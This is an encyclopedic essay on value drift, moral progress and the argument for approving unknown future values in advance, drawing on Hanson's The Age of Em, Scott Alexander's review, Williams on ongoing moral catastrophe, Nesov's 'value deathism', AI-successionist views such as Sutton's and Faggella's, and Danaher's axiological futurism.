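# Value drift and whether to approve unknown future values in advance

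## Value drift, moral progress and the dispute over The Age of Em

Value drift is a change in what a person or society ultimately cares about that nobody steers. The change need not be an improvement by the standards of those who held the earlier values. Philosophers discuss value drift alongside moral progress because examples of both come from the same history. Earlier generations widely condemned lending at interest, interracial marriage and sex between men, all of which many people now accept.

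Some people conclude from this history that, because past generations were wrong to fear the values that replaced theirs, the present one should welcome whatever comes next. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, attacked that conclusion in *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), describing people who "pre-approve" of any value changes the future may bring. Pre-approving means accepting future values as better before anyone knows what they are. How reasonable this is depends a good deal on the kind of change, and people use "our values changed" to describe several different things.

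### Facts, means and ends

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person values because it leads to something else they value. Nora Ammann's essay *Premise one* (2023), on whether human values are fixed, gives an example. Someone likes chocolates, believes that a yellow box contains some, and so wants the box at hand. When they find the box empty, they lose interest in it. Their instrumental value changed because their belief about the box changed, but they still like chocolate as much as before.

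The history of lending at interest has the same structure on a larger scale. The medieval Church called it usury and considered it sinful at any rate. Mayyasi, in *Of money and morals*, retells a story that the French cardinal Jacques de Vitry wrote for preachers in the early 1200s. A family buries a moneylender with a third of their inheritance around his neck, reopens the grave to get the money back, and finds demons filling his mouth with red-hot coins. The condemnation rested partly on a view of what money is. Aristotle thought money was sterile, and the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued that charging for the use of money was selling the same thing twice, like selling wine and then charging separately for the right to drink it. In biblical times, the typical loan also went to a neighbour in trouble, so interest looked like profiting from misfortune.

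Between the 1100s and the 1500s, some of the Scholastics, the clerical scholars of the medieval universities, noticed that a merchant who lends his money for a year cannot put it into a trading venture that year and may never see it again. This changed their factual beliefs, meaning their beliefs about how the world works rather than about right and wrong. If the lender gives something up, a charge that compensates him need not be unjust. Catholic moralists called the forgone profit *lucrum cessans*. According to Church Life Journal's *Revisiting the Catholic Prohibition of Usury*, accepting it as a ground for interest meant recognizing that money is productive. *Usury and Interest* (Advent, 2024) describes how later followers of Aquinas developed his theory until it allowed anyone with the proper intention to charge interest. On that account, they kept the principle of fair exchange and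 changed only how they applied it.

The ban on interest also worked as a means to an end. Mayyasi reports that the economists José Scheinkman and Edward Glaeser see usury laws as a kind of social insurance, since they let poor people borrow cheaply in an emergency. Suppose a magistrate supports the ban only for this reason. Then trade grows, credit becomes an impersonal market, and the ban begins to keep money from the people who need it. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, warn that a society whose members refrain from lending at interest may stay underdeveloped, with disastrous consequences for welfare. A magistrate who learns this will drop the ban and come to value a market in loans, out of the same concern for the poor. His instrumental values have reversed without any change in his terminal value.

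A change of terminal values looks different. Buchanan and Powell mention people who believe that any insult to their honour requires violent retaliation. A man might prize this kind of honour for its own sake, while his grandson cares nothing for it. The grandfather knew the risk of dying in a duel and thought honour was worth it, so new information about how many duellists die doesn't explain their disagreement. A rough test is to ask whether someone would return to the old judgement if they learned that the old factual beliefs were true, as the magistrate would and the grandson would not.

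Historical changes in values seldom involve only beliefs or only ends. Mayyasi also thinks that modern people have lost the Scholastics' sense that debt is fundamentally a moral matter, and if he is right, ends changed along with beliefs. The distinction still matters for pre-approval, because a person can readily agree in advance to whatever better information will teach them about means, while agreeing in advance to new ends is a much larger commitment.

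### Replacement, development and refinement

Ammann sorts value changes by what becomes of the old value. In value replacement, a new value displaces one that the person held on the same issue: Anna eats meat, comes to think differently about the moral standing of animals, and turns vegetarian. In value development, the person gains a value without losing any, as when Bob, who prizes courage and goes on prizing it, comes to prize compassion as well. Value refinement yields a more nuanced version of a value already held. Clara once took honesty to forbid only the telling of known falsehoods, and now takes it to forbid deception by literally true statements too. (A change of weight can matter as much as a change of content. IPBES's *Value change*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, counts a shift in how people rank their values as value change in its own right.)

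Refinement seems the easiest of these to accept in advance, because the younger Clara would recognise the later value as her own. But Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone differently, since otherwise a value that was there all along has simply unfolded. Clara could have refined her idea of honesty in another direction, such as towards a view about white lies or about whether honesty from duty is as good as honesty from character. Her younger self might have welcomed one outcome and disliked another. Ammann also requires that the change show in how the person reasons and acts, and she excludes behaviour under compulsion, such as obedience at gunpoint.

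A sceptic might reply that all these are changes of means, and that a person's deepest values never change. Garry, another of Ammann's examples, learns to love poetry, but perhaps he always wanted pleasure and has found a new source of it. If that were true of everyone, nobody would need to fear their own future values, although their descendants might still have different ones. Ammann answers that one can always postulate a deeper value after the fact, so the hypothesis fits any change and therefore explains nothing. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure, for example, does not help predict whether he will come to like jazz. This is a good reply to a sceptic who is free to add deeper values whenever one is needed, but it is weaker against one who names the fixed values beforehand and sticks to the list. Ammann leaves the matter open.

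Her positive argument starts from the limits of human minds. People are born without complete knowledge of the world, so they meet situations on which they have no evaluative stance and have to form one. New methods of contraception, for instance, raised questions about sex, marriage and the role of women that had not arisen under earlier constraints.

The argument matters because the standard formal account of rational choice makes value change look like a mistake. In expected utility theory, an agent assigns each possible outcome *o* a number *u(o)* for how good it is, and chooses the act *a* that maximises

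Σ *p(o | a)* × *u(o)*,

where *p(o | a)* is the probability of the outcome given the act. New information alters *p*, which is how the yellow box loses its appeal. Nothing in the theory alters *u*. Worse, an agent who now judges by *u* has a reason to resist any change to a different scale *u′*. With the same information and the same options, the act that scores highest on *u′* can at best tie, on *u*, with the act that the agent would have chosen anyway. Ammann notes that on this theory any change of genuine values counts as undesirable drift, as a failure of rationality, or as both. But the proof assumes that *u* already covers every outcome. Where a person has no settled view of a situation, the forming of one betrays nothing they held before. So the theory tells most clearly against value replacement and less clearly against value development, though even there a new value will sometimes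 compete with the old ones for the same money or the same afternoon.

### Drift, progress and lock-in

Moral progress is a change in values or conduct that is an improvement. "Drift" describes how a change comes about and "progress" describes its worth, so one change can be both. Many writers blur this distinction by using "drift" as a term of complaint. The entry *Value drift* on the online forum LessWrong uses the term neutrally, for values changing over time, often in ways that nobody originally intended. The entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says that people may grow wiser and adopt more sensible positions over time, yet may also want to avoid drifting away from positions they now hold dear. Its example is a conversation with one's future self, who has moved to the opposite end of the political spectrum. Some people would recoil and want to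 stop the change, while the future self would presumably say that they had learned something.

Lending at interest divides observers in the same way. Buchanan and Powell call its acceptance a case of "proper de-moralization", in which people rightly come to see behaviour they had thought impermissible as neutral or even commendable. They list it with profit-seeking, premarital sex and interracial marriage, and say openly that they assume a broadly liberal moral outlook. De Vitry would have called the same change a corruption. It is also unclear whether anyone steered it. Mayyasi presents the Scholastics' arguments alongside a less flattering explanation from the economists Robert Ekelund and Robert Hébert, who treat the medieval Church as a monopolist in salvation. On their account, rival churches competed for believers after the Reformation by demanding less of them. If they are right, the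 change came about through drift, though Buchanan and Powell could still count the result as progress. Anyone who calls it progress is taking a side on lending and needs to explain the standard they are using.

Value lock-in is a state in which the values that steer a society stop changing for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, defines it as the event that brings this about. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* uses a stricter sense, in which nobody can change the values that determine the long-term future anymore. The economist Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* describes two routes to such a state. A lasting power with stable values might take over the world and forbid deviation, or competition in a stable universe, with nobody in charge, might make the fittest values the most common. On the second route, drift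 itself ends in lock-in. Lock-in can preserve good values as easily as bad ones, so wanting to prevent drift is different from wanting good values, and it raises separate policy questions.

### Hanson's forecast and Alexander's objection

Alexander wrote his objection in response to *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), which describes a society with foreign values in unusual detail. In the *Introduction* and opening chapters, Hanson imagines that within roughly a century engineers will learn to scan a human brain, record its cells and connections, and build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. He calls this model an "em", short for emulation. A good em would respond much as the original person would, and could hold a job.

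Most of the forecast follows from ems being easy to copy, like other software. An employer with a thousand vacancies can fill them all with copies of one excellent worker. The supply of labour becomes practically unlimited, and wages fall to about the cost of the hardware that an em runs on. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs, people with the drive of Olympic medalists or heads of state. These ems work for at least half of their waking hours, and "they love their jobs". Many are "spurs", copies that split off for a task of several hours and then end or retire to a far slower speed. A typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed, so an era of a year or two would seem to ems to last for millennia.

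Ems are poor, but they work and play in luxurious virtual surroundings, without intense hunger, grime, illness or pain. Alexander gives an example of how they might be content while working constantly. A firm lets one em take a holiday every day, makes a thousand copies of it each morning, works the copies for twenty-four hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holiday, yet at any moment 99.9 per cent of the firm's ems are at work.

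Hanson argues that as industry made people richer, they moved from the values typical of subsistence farmers, such as conformity, religion and trust in authority, towards the tolerance and love of leisure typical of foragers. Ems live near subsistence, and he guesses that they would move back towards farmer values. He expects their society to be more religious, less democratic and more sharply divided into classes. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson says he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent without assuming that they do.

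Hanson knows that many readers will want to prevent such a future, and he grants that doing so may be true to their core values. He asks them first to try hard to see the era as its typical residents would, to notice what the residents enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to their criticisms of the present. He writes that being an em seems good to most ems. His request reflects a doubt about moral progress. He thinks new habits and attitudes owe less to moral learning than people believe and more to adaptation to new circumstances, and he observes that people in each era have thought their own ways superior to earlier ones. That observation gives as much reason to doubt the ems' good opinion of themselves as the reader's. Hanson does not claim that em values are better, and he says he is mainly trying to foresee what will happen rather than what should.

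Alexander objected to people who reason that, because their traditionalist ancestors were wrong to disapprove of racial equality or secularism, they should endorse all later value changes in advance. He said they stay this open only by refusing to consider futures whose values would truly offend them. He did not include Hanson in this group, and he praised him for describing a future likely to upset even them. He disagreed with Hanson about how good the em world would be. He expected employers to alter em minds with the equivalent of stimulants, and perhaps to take control of their reward centres, until no em could fall in love or let its attention wander.

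In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson mainly argued that breaks, wandering thoughts, love and office friendships help people work well, so competition would tend to repurpose them rather than remove them. He pointed out that people today celebrate workaholics, Alexander among them. He gave no assurance about the long term and thought it reasonable to worry about what would be lost. Some of the disagreement is therefore factual, and evidence about productive minds could in principle narrow it. The rest is about values. Someone who values love and leisure for their own sake still has something to fear if they survive only as long as they make ems more productive, however content the ems are.

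That remaining fear does not depend on anyone building an em, and Alexander doubted that ems would arrive before artificial intelligence. It would apply to any future with values far from present ones, and it leaves three questions about pre-approval. Does past moral progress justify approving future values in advance? Are people who say they accept any future values really open to them, or is this selective openness, in which they make that claim while considering only values close to their own? And if some value changes would be improvements and others disasters, how should people who cannot yet tell them apart weigh the chance of improvement against the risk of disaster?

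## The argument for approving future values in advance

In *Book Review*, Alexander has an imagined speaker argue for pre-approval. The speaker claims to be smarter than their traditionalist ancestors and so to be "totally okay" with a future whose values are even more progressive and shocking. Alexander finds this line of thought infuriating, and an irritated opponent's parody is a poor guide to an argument's strength. The steps of the argument are as follows.

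1. Our ancestors would have condemned many of the values that we now hold.
2. They would have been wrong to condemn them.
3. We stand to our descendants as our ancestors stood to us.
4. Therefore those of our descendants' values that shock us will be better than ours, and we should approve of them now.

The conclusion goes well beyond open-mindedness, because it means approving future values before knowing what they are. An open-minded person promises only to listen to strange moral views before judging them.

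### Humility about present errors

The case for approving future values in advance is better made from humility than from the claim that people today are smarter than their ancestors, which adds nothing to the argument. People in every age have had moral blind spots and have felt no less sure of themselves. If people today have them too, a correct value may well look wrong to them. They would be shocked whether the new value was an improvement or a corruption, so their shock gives them little reason to reject it. A wine judge who learns that she has marked down every unfamiliar grape for twenty years has reason to discount her dislike of the next one. Approval in advance would be a similar correction for a known bias.

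Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, defends the humble starting point. He argues that liberal Western societies are probably in the middle of a moral catastrophe without knowing it. By this he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing, such as slavery or the Holocaust, for which many members of a society share responsibility.

One of Williams's two arguments, the Inductive Worry, is historical. Almost every other society has had terrible blind spots, and he suspects that many of the wrongdoers sincerely believed in what they were doing. The Romans congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, so if present values are the right ones, his generation is the first to see them as common sense. He thinks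 it naive to assume that his generation is the exception. He concludes only that it probably has blind spots too, since some generation may eventually get everything right. But he expects that generation to have parents who got nearly everything right, and his own parents did not.

His other argument, the Disjunctive Worry, is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident in each of fifteen independent claims, such as that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe, that the high rate of imprisonment is not one, and that the neglect of world poverty is not one. Their confidence that all fifteen are true should be

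0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

They should therefore think it more likely than not that at least one of the fifteen is false. Williams calls these figures very conservative. A full list would have far more than fifteen entries, and some of the errors would be well over 5 per cent likely. On many questions a society could also err in either direction, for instance by punishing criminals more harshly than they deserve or more leniently than their victims deserve.

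Williams's argument supports pre-approval only up to a point, because present practices could be wrong in opposite directions. If he is right, people today should believe that some present practice is badly wrong, without knowing which one or in which direction the error lies. A future society that punished criminals with great cruelty would shock them, and so would one that had emptied its prisons. Humility makes them less confident in the present arrangement, but they still don't know which alternative would be better, or whether either would be. Williams uses Aristotle's remark that there are many ways to fail and only one way to succeed to cast doubt on the status quo, but it casts as much doubt on a replacement that nobody has examined. He also says that a society that had not yet recognised its error could only make random changes, as likely to be for the worse as for the better.

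Williams therefore recommends inquiry and flexibility. He wants faster progress in ethics and in the sciences that ethics relies on, and ways for good ideas to spread from experts to the public. He wants societies to save money for the cost of reform, and to pass laws that lapse unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861 in the hope of preventing civil war. If the states had ratified it, the federal government would have lost the power to abolish slavery, and no later amendment could have restored that power. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong.

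Williams comes closest to deferring to the future in wanting later people, who will know more, to be free to change what earlier people decided. But a person who leaves a decision to others can still argue with them about it and later conclude that they decided badly, which someone who approves their values in advance has given up.

A person can also be humble about present values and still have a view about where they are wrong. A blog post that shares Williams's title, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, endorses his argument, but its writer believes in an ongoing catastrophe mostly because he or she thinks factory farming is one. Someone who believes this has reason to welcome a future in which factory farms close and to dread one in which they spread, though both futures might shock the average meat-eater today.

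### Testing the premises

The usual examples offered to show that earlier generations would have condemned many present values are selective. People draw them from values that survived and that they hold, and leave out changes that would have shocked the same ancestors but that hardly anyone now defends. An English villager of 1700 would presumably have recoiled at both votes for women and the compulsory sterilisation laws of the early twentieth century, but only the first reaction is cited as something ancestors got wrong.

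The premise that the ancestors were wrong is less informative than it seems, because anyone who holds a value thinks that people who would have condemned it were mistaken. If a fascist power had won the Second World War and raised several generations of believers, those believers could also say that their liberal ancestors would have wrongly condemned their values. So the premise needs better support than present opinion. Sometimes it has that support. Medieval critics of lending at interest, for example, could have come to see by their own standards that they were partly mistaken. But such examples support accepting only future changes that come from better information.

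The comparison between our ancestors and ourselves supports the argument only if the next changes in values will turn out as well as the last ones did, which depends on what causes them. It is not enough that people today are as fallible as people were then, though that is hard to deny. Hanson forecast that poor ems would return to farmer values. In that case, people could be just as fallible as before and still see the changes they had learned to like reversed once the wealth that caused them was gone.

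### From "some" to "all"

Even if all three premises are true, they establish only that some values that would have shocked our ancestors were improvements, and make it reasonable to expect that some future values that shock us will be improvements too. They don't support the conclusion that all such future values will be improvements.

Suppose historians could list every past change of values that would have shocked the people who lived before it, and that 6 in 10 of these changes were improvements. Someone who knows only that a future value is shocking could then give it at most a 6 in 10 chance of being an improvement. Even that estimate assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the historians, who hold the values that prevailed, judged the changes fairly. Learning more about a particular value could raise or lower the estimate, but someone who approves it in advance has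 decided not to wait for that information.

Shock may not even be a sign of progress. Suppose that 60 of 100 past changes were improvements, and that 9 in 10 of both the improvements and the other changes shocked people. Improvements then make up 54 of the 90 changes that shocked people and 6 of the 10 that didn't. That is 60% in both cases, so knowing that a change shocked people doesn't help to tell whether it was an improvement. Someone who reads only about the improvements may still come to see shock as a sign of moral progress, because nearly all of them caused it.

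Pre-approval also covers every future change at once. If each of five independent changes has a 6 in 10 chance of being an improvement, the chance that all five are improvements is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. Even if each change had the 95 per cent chance that Williams uses in his example, the chance that fifteen changes would all be improvements is only 46 per cent. His arithmetic makes it hard to be confident that present morality contains no serious error, and the same applies to future morality.

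A defender could instead make the weaker claim that future values will be better on balance. The numbers above don't refute this claim, which depends on how bad the bad changes are as well as how common they are. But the defender would then be giving up the approval of *any* change, which is what Alexander objected to.

### The same argument in 1900

People in the past could also have used this argument. A European liberal in 1900 might have known that many of her ancestors would have condemned religious toleration and the abolition of slavery, and thought they would have been wrong. Expecting her descendants to find her equally backward, she might have approved in advance of the values of the twentieth century, including any that would shock her. She would then have approved of the values of National Socialism and Stalinism, which both took hold within forty years.

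Someone who approves future values in advance cannot exclude terrible ones on the ground that their followers are insincere. Williams finds it plausible that some Nazis honestly believed they were improving the human condition in the long run, but he still judges their lives to have been spectacular moral failures. If the approver meant to approve only good values, her approval amounts to saying that good values are good, which does not help her judge any particular value.

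Defenders of pre-approval can reply that these movements were temporary deviations. National Socialism held power for twelve years and the Soviet Union lasted about seventy, and most people today reject what both stood for. Defenders might add that, judged over centuries, the liberal of 1900 was right to trust the future. This reply has some merit, because a terrible generation does not prove that the long run will be terrible, and approving the values of the year 2500 carries a different risk from approving those of the next thirty years.

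But the reply narrows the original principle, so that people should approve only of values that last. Nobody in 1933 could be sure which values would last. Lasting is also a poor test of worth, since slavery lasted for thousands of years. Calling a movement a deviation assumes that history has a main direction and that this direction is good, which needs its own historical evidence.

The reply has a further problem. National Socialism ended because armies defeated it, not because people gradually lost interest in it. Many of the people who fought it or hid its victims did so because they found its values abhorrent. If everyone in 1933 had accepted the new values in advance, nobody would have had that motive to resist. The good outcome the defender points to therefore depended partly on people who did not do what the defender recommends.

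The defender might also say that the Nazis' real mistakes were factual, and that pre-approval concerns only values. Williams compares two imaginary anti-Semites. One supports genocide because he thinks it a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, and the other because he believes that all Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilisation. Williams doesn't consider either much guiltier than the other, since both take part in the same project. The distinction between values and factual beliefs would have been little comfort to the liberal of 1900, because a society's new values and new factual beliefs arrive together, and she could not have accepted the values without also living under the beliefs.

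### Whether inevitable change should be welcome

Other people accept future values because they expect change to come whether anyone likes it or not, without claiming that the new values will be better. An exchange in 2010 concerned this attitude. Ben Goertzel, a researcher working towards AI with general intelligence, had disputed the claim that anyone who built such a system without proving it safe would very probably cause human extinction. One reason was that he doubted human value was particularly fragile, since it had changed over time and already took many forms.

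Hanson discussed Goertzel's essay in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. He thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures with different values from ours, who behave in ways people today would dislike. Yet he called it "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to deviate from ours, as ours have from our ancestors'. Preventing this would take something like a world government, and the risks of attempting one any time soon seemed worse to him.

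Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, answered both men and called their attitude "value deathism", after a common way of coping with death. People don't want to die but believe they can hardly avoid it, and some relieve the tension by deciding that death is an illusion, as believers in an afterlife do, or that it is good. Nesov pointed out that whether people can avoid something and whether it is desirable are separate questions. If future people pursue other ends, the future will be worse by present values than it could have been, however hard that is to prevent. He added that gradual change makes the loss easy to overlook, because a slow replacement of human values would seem like business as usual even if a sudden one with the same result would alarm people.

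What is possible does affect what people should aim at. Someone who learns that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compasses should stop trying. But this only shows that some efforts are pointless. It does not turn failure into success. The inevitability of some change in values also doesn't make every particular change inevitable, just as the certainty of death doesn't make it pointless to look before crossing the road.

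Nesov's criticism fits Hanson only in part. Hanson admits that something is lost when he calls a change "not ideal", and he can argue that a world government would be worse without pretending that the change is good. A person might accept that comparison and still regret the outcome, as one might regret a disease whose only treatment is more dangerous. Goertzel's remark is different because it is partly a factual prediction. If human values are as robust as he thinks, people may keep changing their minds about sex or religion while still caring about kindness and fairness. The loss Nesov describes would then be real but perhaps small. Neither man's position supports pre-approval, since Hanson expects changes that people today would dislike and Goertzel expects values to change without being destroyed.

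The criticism also includes a guess that people call a change good because they feel unable to stop it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay of October 2025, makes a similar guess about people who would like AI to replace humanity. It suggests that dwelling on human cruelty and irrationality helps resolve an inner conflict by making replacement seem less tragic. Such explanations may be correct, but they don't show that the belief is false, since a belief adopted for comfort can still be true.

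Alexander's response resembles Nesov's. He agrees with Hanson that traditionalist ancestors would be as horrified by the present as some people now are by the em world. But he asks whether people could admit that their values are provincial and arbitrary and still defend them, at any sacrifice, because the values are theirs. Someone who takes this position doesn't claim to be wiser than their descendants, so reminding them that their ancestors were wrong won't change their mind. But a slaveholder in 1850 could have taken the same position, and a defender of pre-approval can fairly ask what Alexander would have said to him. Williams's discussion of the Corwin Amendment suggests that the slaveholder should have doubted himself enough to leave later generations free to abolish slavery. He would have had to concede more than Alexander's position requires, but he wouldn't have had to endorse whatever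 those generations might choose.

Today the argument from inevitability comes up most often in discussions of AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training software through reward), told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that digital intelligences or augmented humans will inevitably succeed present humans. He argued that no single authority can stop it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He encouraged people to think positively about this, and said it would be "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one wants. But he allowed that the outcome might be bad and wanted any change to be voluntary. Asked in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026) whether humans would become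 irrelevant if his new company succeeded, he said he didn't think so at all. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, goes further and hopes for a "worthy successor", which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes as an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. In a remark to the Wall Street Journal quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he denied that moral value will always reside in creatures with opposable thumbs. But the word "worthy" sets a condition, so even he doesn't welcome successors regardless of their values. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told Faggella's symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Patel accepted Sutton's argument that succession is coming but made his approval conditional. He said that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of humans if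 they expected it to be Nazis, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s should have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting it.

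## Why people imagine only mildly different future values

Alexander also doubts that people who say they approve of any future values really mean it. In *Book Review*, he says that they stay cheerful by narrowing "any possible future values" to values slightly more progressive than their own, and that they shout down anyone who describes a future whose values sound bad. He compares this to tolerating everyone except the one group a person actually dislikes.

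This selective openness need not be dishonest. People can sincerely believe they would accept any future values if they have only ever thought of examples they would accept. The charge is also separate from the weaknesses in the argument for pre-approval. People can hold a conclusion for bad reasons, but if Alexander is right, many who state this one don't hold it at all.

### A story in which rape is legal

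Alexander's evidence is an anecdote about a science-fiction story he once read. The story was set in a fairly ordinary imagined future, with starships, aliens, confederations of planets and an economy without scarcity, except that rape was legal and people considered opposing it as bigoted as opposing homosexuality seems today. He recalls that everybody got really angry with the author and said it was offensive even to speculate about such a thing.

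Alexander doesn't name the story, but it is probably *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality who founded LessWrong, published in instalments in 2009. It has starships, two alien species and a prosperous future humanity that has legalised rape. It also first appeared on Overcoming Bias, the blog that Hanson ran and that Alexander says he began reading around 2008.

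The detail takes up less than a page of the fourth instalment, Yudkowsky's *Interlude with the Confessor* (2009). Akon, who commands a human ship, is asked by his Confessor, an adviser more than five hundred years old, whether he knows that nonconsensual sex was once illegal. Akon has heard of this "Prohibition", assumes everyone was glad when it ended, and pities his ancestors for how dull their flirting must have been. The Confessor replies that when their children legalised rape, he and others who remembered the ancient world thought the future had gone wrong and nearly tried to overthrow the government. Akon asks whether they were really such prudes. The Confessor says their reaction came from a memory of disaster, and gives up trying to explain.

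He doesn't say that his descendants were right, but he thinks that people like him remember too much suffering to be allowed to decide for humankind. Instead, they advise and try not to be too shocked. He therefore defers to values that horrify him, which few readers would find easy. People today would have to do something close to this to approve unknown future values in advance.

Yudkowsky only partly explained why he included the detail. He introduces the novella as an illustration of some points about metaethics and rational conduct. In the comments under the instalment, he called the legal change a complicated "Weirdtopia" premise whose implications the story mostly leaves out, and admitted to a hidden motive connected with an entirely different story. In his essay *Building Weirdtopia*, he writes that utopias and dystopias both confirm readers' existing moral sensibilities, since readers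 enjoy one, hate the other and feel vindicated by both. A weirdtopia is a third kind of future that goes in a different direction.

In a companion essay, *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky writes that Benjamin Franklin, if dropped into the early twenty-first century, would probably agree that life had improved but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. He expects a good future to have the same effect on people today because it is better. He was writing about a different story of his, so the essay is only indirect evidence of what he intended in this one. But one reader of the novella explained the scene this way, as a reminder that every century has contained things that people one or two centuries earlier would have thought outrageous.

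The comments don't fit Alexander's memory of universal anger. Several readers loved the story and hardly mentioned the detail. Others were angry, but mainly about how Yudkowsky had handled it. One woman wrote that he should have thought about rape as a means of torturing and dominating women before mentioning it casually in a badly explained line. Another reader pointed out that authors who want a shocking example keep choosing one that is much harder for women than for men to discuss calmly. A Goodreads reviewer asked why it had to be rape and proposed a bright future in which chopping off other people's arms is legal. Alexander may have been thinking of another story or of complaints made elsewhere, or he may have exaggerated.

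Yet the thread supports his suspicion in a way he doesn't mention. Many readers who were willing to discuss the premise tried to make it harmless. One suggested that when these people say "rape", readers should think "tickle fight". Another supposed that everyone might carry a small security robot, so that only people who had opted out of protection were at risk. A third compared unwanted sex in that society to an unwanted conversation. Yudkowsky said he imagined the boundaries of consent redrawn, with some acts still reserved for a chosen partner. One participant objected that such readings try too hard to make the premise acceptable, and that a future made acceptable in this way would no longer be shocking. He was right about the effect, because the readers had replaced a value they rejected with unfamiliar manners they could live with.

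### Three futures of increasing difficulty

We can test whether someone is selectively open by describing futures increasingly far from their present values and asking at each step whether they still approve. For example, we could try this with a liberal who eats meat and says she would welcome whatever her great-grandchildren come to value.

In the first future, meat is illegal. Schoolchildren learn about her generation's farms much as children now learn about bear-baiting. She may be embarrassed, and she may miss eating meat, but she will probably still approve, because she already thinks animal suffering is bad and her descendants have taken that belief more seriously than she did.

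In the second future, people have abolished privacy and the family. Anyone can read anyone else's messages or look into their home. Children grow up in public nurseries without knowing who their parents are, and people condemn favoring one's own child as we condemn nepotism in government. The liberal is likely to hesitate over this future, though some people would already welcome part of it. Plato proposed in the *Republic* that the ruling class should hold children in common, and today a few writers look forward to a society without secrets.

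She can keep approving of this future if she supposes that nobody hides anything because nobody has reason to be afraid, and that the nurseries give every child more love than most parents do. But then she is approving of safety and love, which she already values, and has accepted only new means of getting them. To test whether she accepts new ends, we have to specify that the children are no happier than children today, and that the adults simply don't care about the attachments she cares about.

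In the third future, people have restored slavery, or they fill stadiums to enjoy watching prisoners suffer. They are educated and sincere. They know the facts about pain as well as she does, and they consider her objections a superstition of the early twenty-first century. The slaves are not secretly content, and the cruelty does not prevent some greater harm. Almost anyone who claims to accept whatever values the future holds would presumably reject these, and rejecting even one set of values makes the claim false.

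The easier cases cannot do this work, because someone who is selectively open would answer them in the same way as someone who is open to anything. Suppose that the two kinds of people are equally common, and that a person who is open to anything always says yes. Suppose that a selectively open person says yes to the meat ban 95 per cent of the time, to the second future 40 per cent of the time, and to the third 1 per cent of the time. After a yes to the meat ban alone, the probability that the speaker is open to anything is

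1 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51,

which is hardly more than the 0.5 it started at. A yes to the second future alone would raise it to 1 / 1.4, or about 71 per cent, and a yes to the third to about 99 per cent. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give the same order. People who offer their relaxed attitude to vegetarian or sexually freer descendants as proof of an open mind are offering an answer that would be much the same if their minds were closed to everything further away.

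Which cases are hardest to accept depends on who is taking the test. A cattle farmer whose family has raised animals for six generations may find the meat ban harder than the loss of privacy. A devout traditionalist may find that "slightly more progressive" values already violate what he cares about most, so accepting them would show real openness, at least in that direction. The case has to conflict with the values of the person answering, whether or not it would shock people in general. The test also compares only whole futures, so it leaves out the possibility that many mild steps might add up to a terrible future.

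Someone who answered yes to every question would be consistent, and Alexander's second charge would not apply to them. They would still face the objection that nothing in the history of moral progress supports so much trust.

### How many directions values could take

The three futures above are only a few examples from a much larger range. In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher of technology Danaher proposes mapping that range systematically. An axiology is a theory of what is good and bad, and Danaher calls the full set of possible axiologies "axiological possibility space". He describes an axiology by four things: the goods and evils it includes, the beings whose good counts, the ranking of these goods and beings, and the attitude to take towards what is valued, such as maximising or protecting it.

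An axiology can change when people add or remove items from the list of goods and evils, widen or narrow the circle of beings who matter morally, or rank goods or beings differently. Danaher treats the end of slavery and the enfranchisement of women as a widening of the circle or a more equal ranking within it, and the rise of fascism as the reverse. Each kind of change can therefore go in either direction. Someone who thinks of the future as slightly more progressive tends to picture a wider circle and fewer sexual prohibitions, and to forget that the circle can also shrink and old prohibitions can return.

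Even a small part of the map is larger than it looks. Danaher gives a sample list of ten goods: pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, knowledge, friendship, beauty, education, health, money, family and food. If a society ranks them strictly, with no ties, there are

10! = 3,628,800

possible rankings. From any one of them, a society can reach nine others by swapping two neighbours on the list, for example by putting health just above friendship instead of just below it. A person who considers only such changes has considered nine alternatives out of more than three and a half million. Most of the rest are of little interest, and many would never occur, so the count does not measure how likely a large change is. It does show how little of "any" a person has covered after picturing a few small adjustments.

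Danaher recommends starting with a few dimensions at a time. Theories of equality, for instance, differ in how much weight they give to equality of opportunity and to equality of outcome, which yields a two-by-two grid of possible societies. Adding freedom and well-being makes the grid harder to picture, and he suggests that computers could help beyond two or three dimensions. Some combinations may be impossible, because a society might not be able to maximise both freedom and equality. The method has a practical advantage over intuition, because people can notice an empty cell in a grid and consider a future they would otherwise have overlooked.

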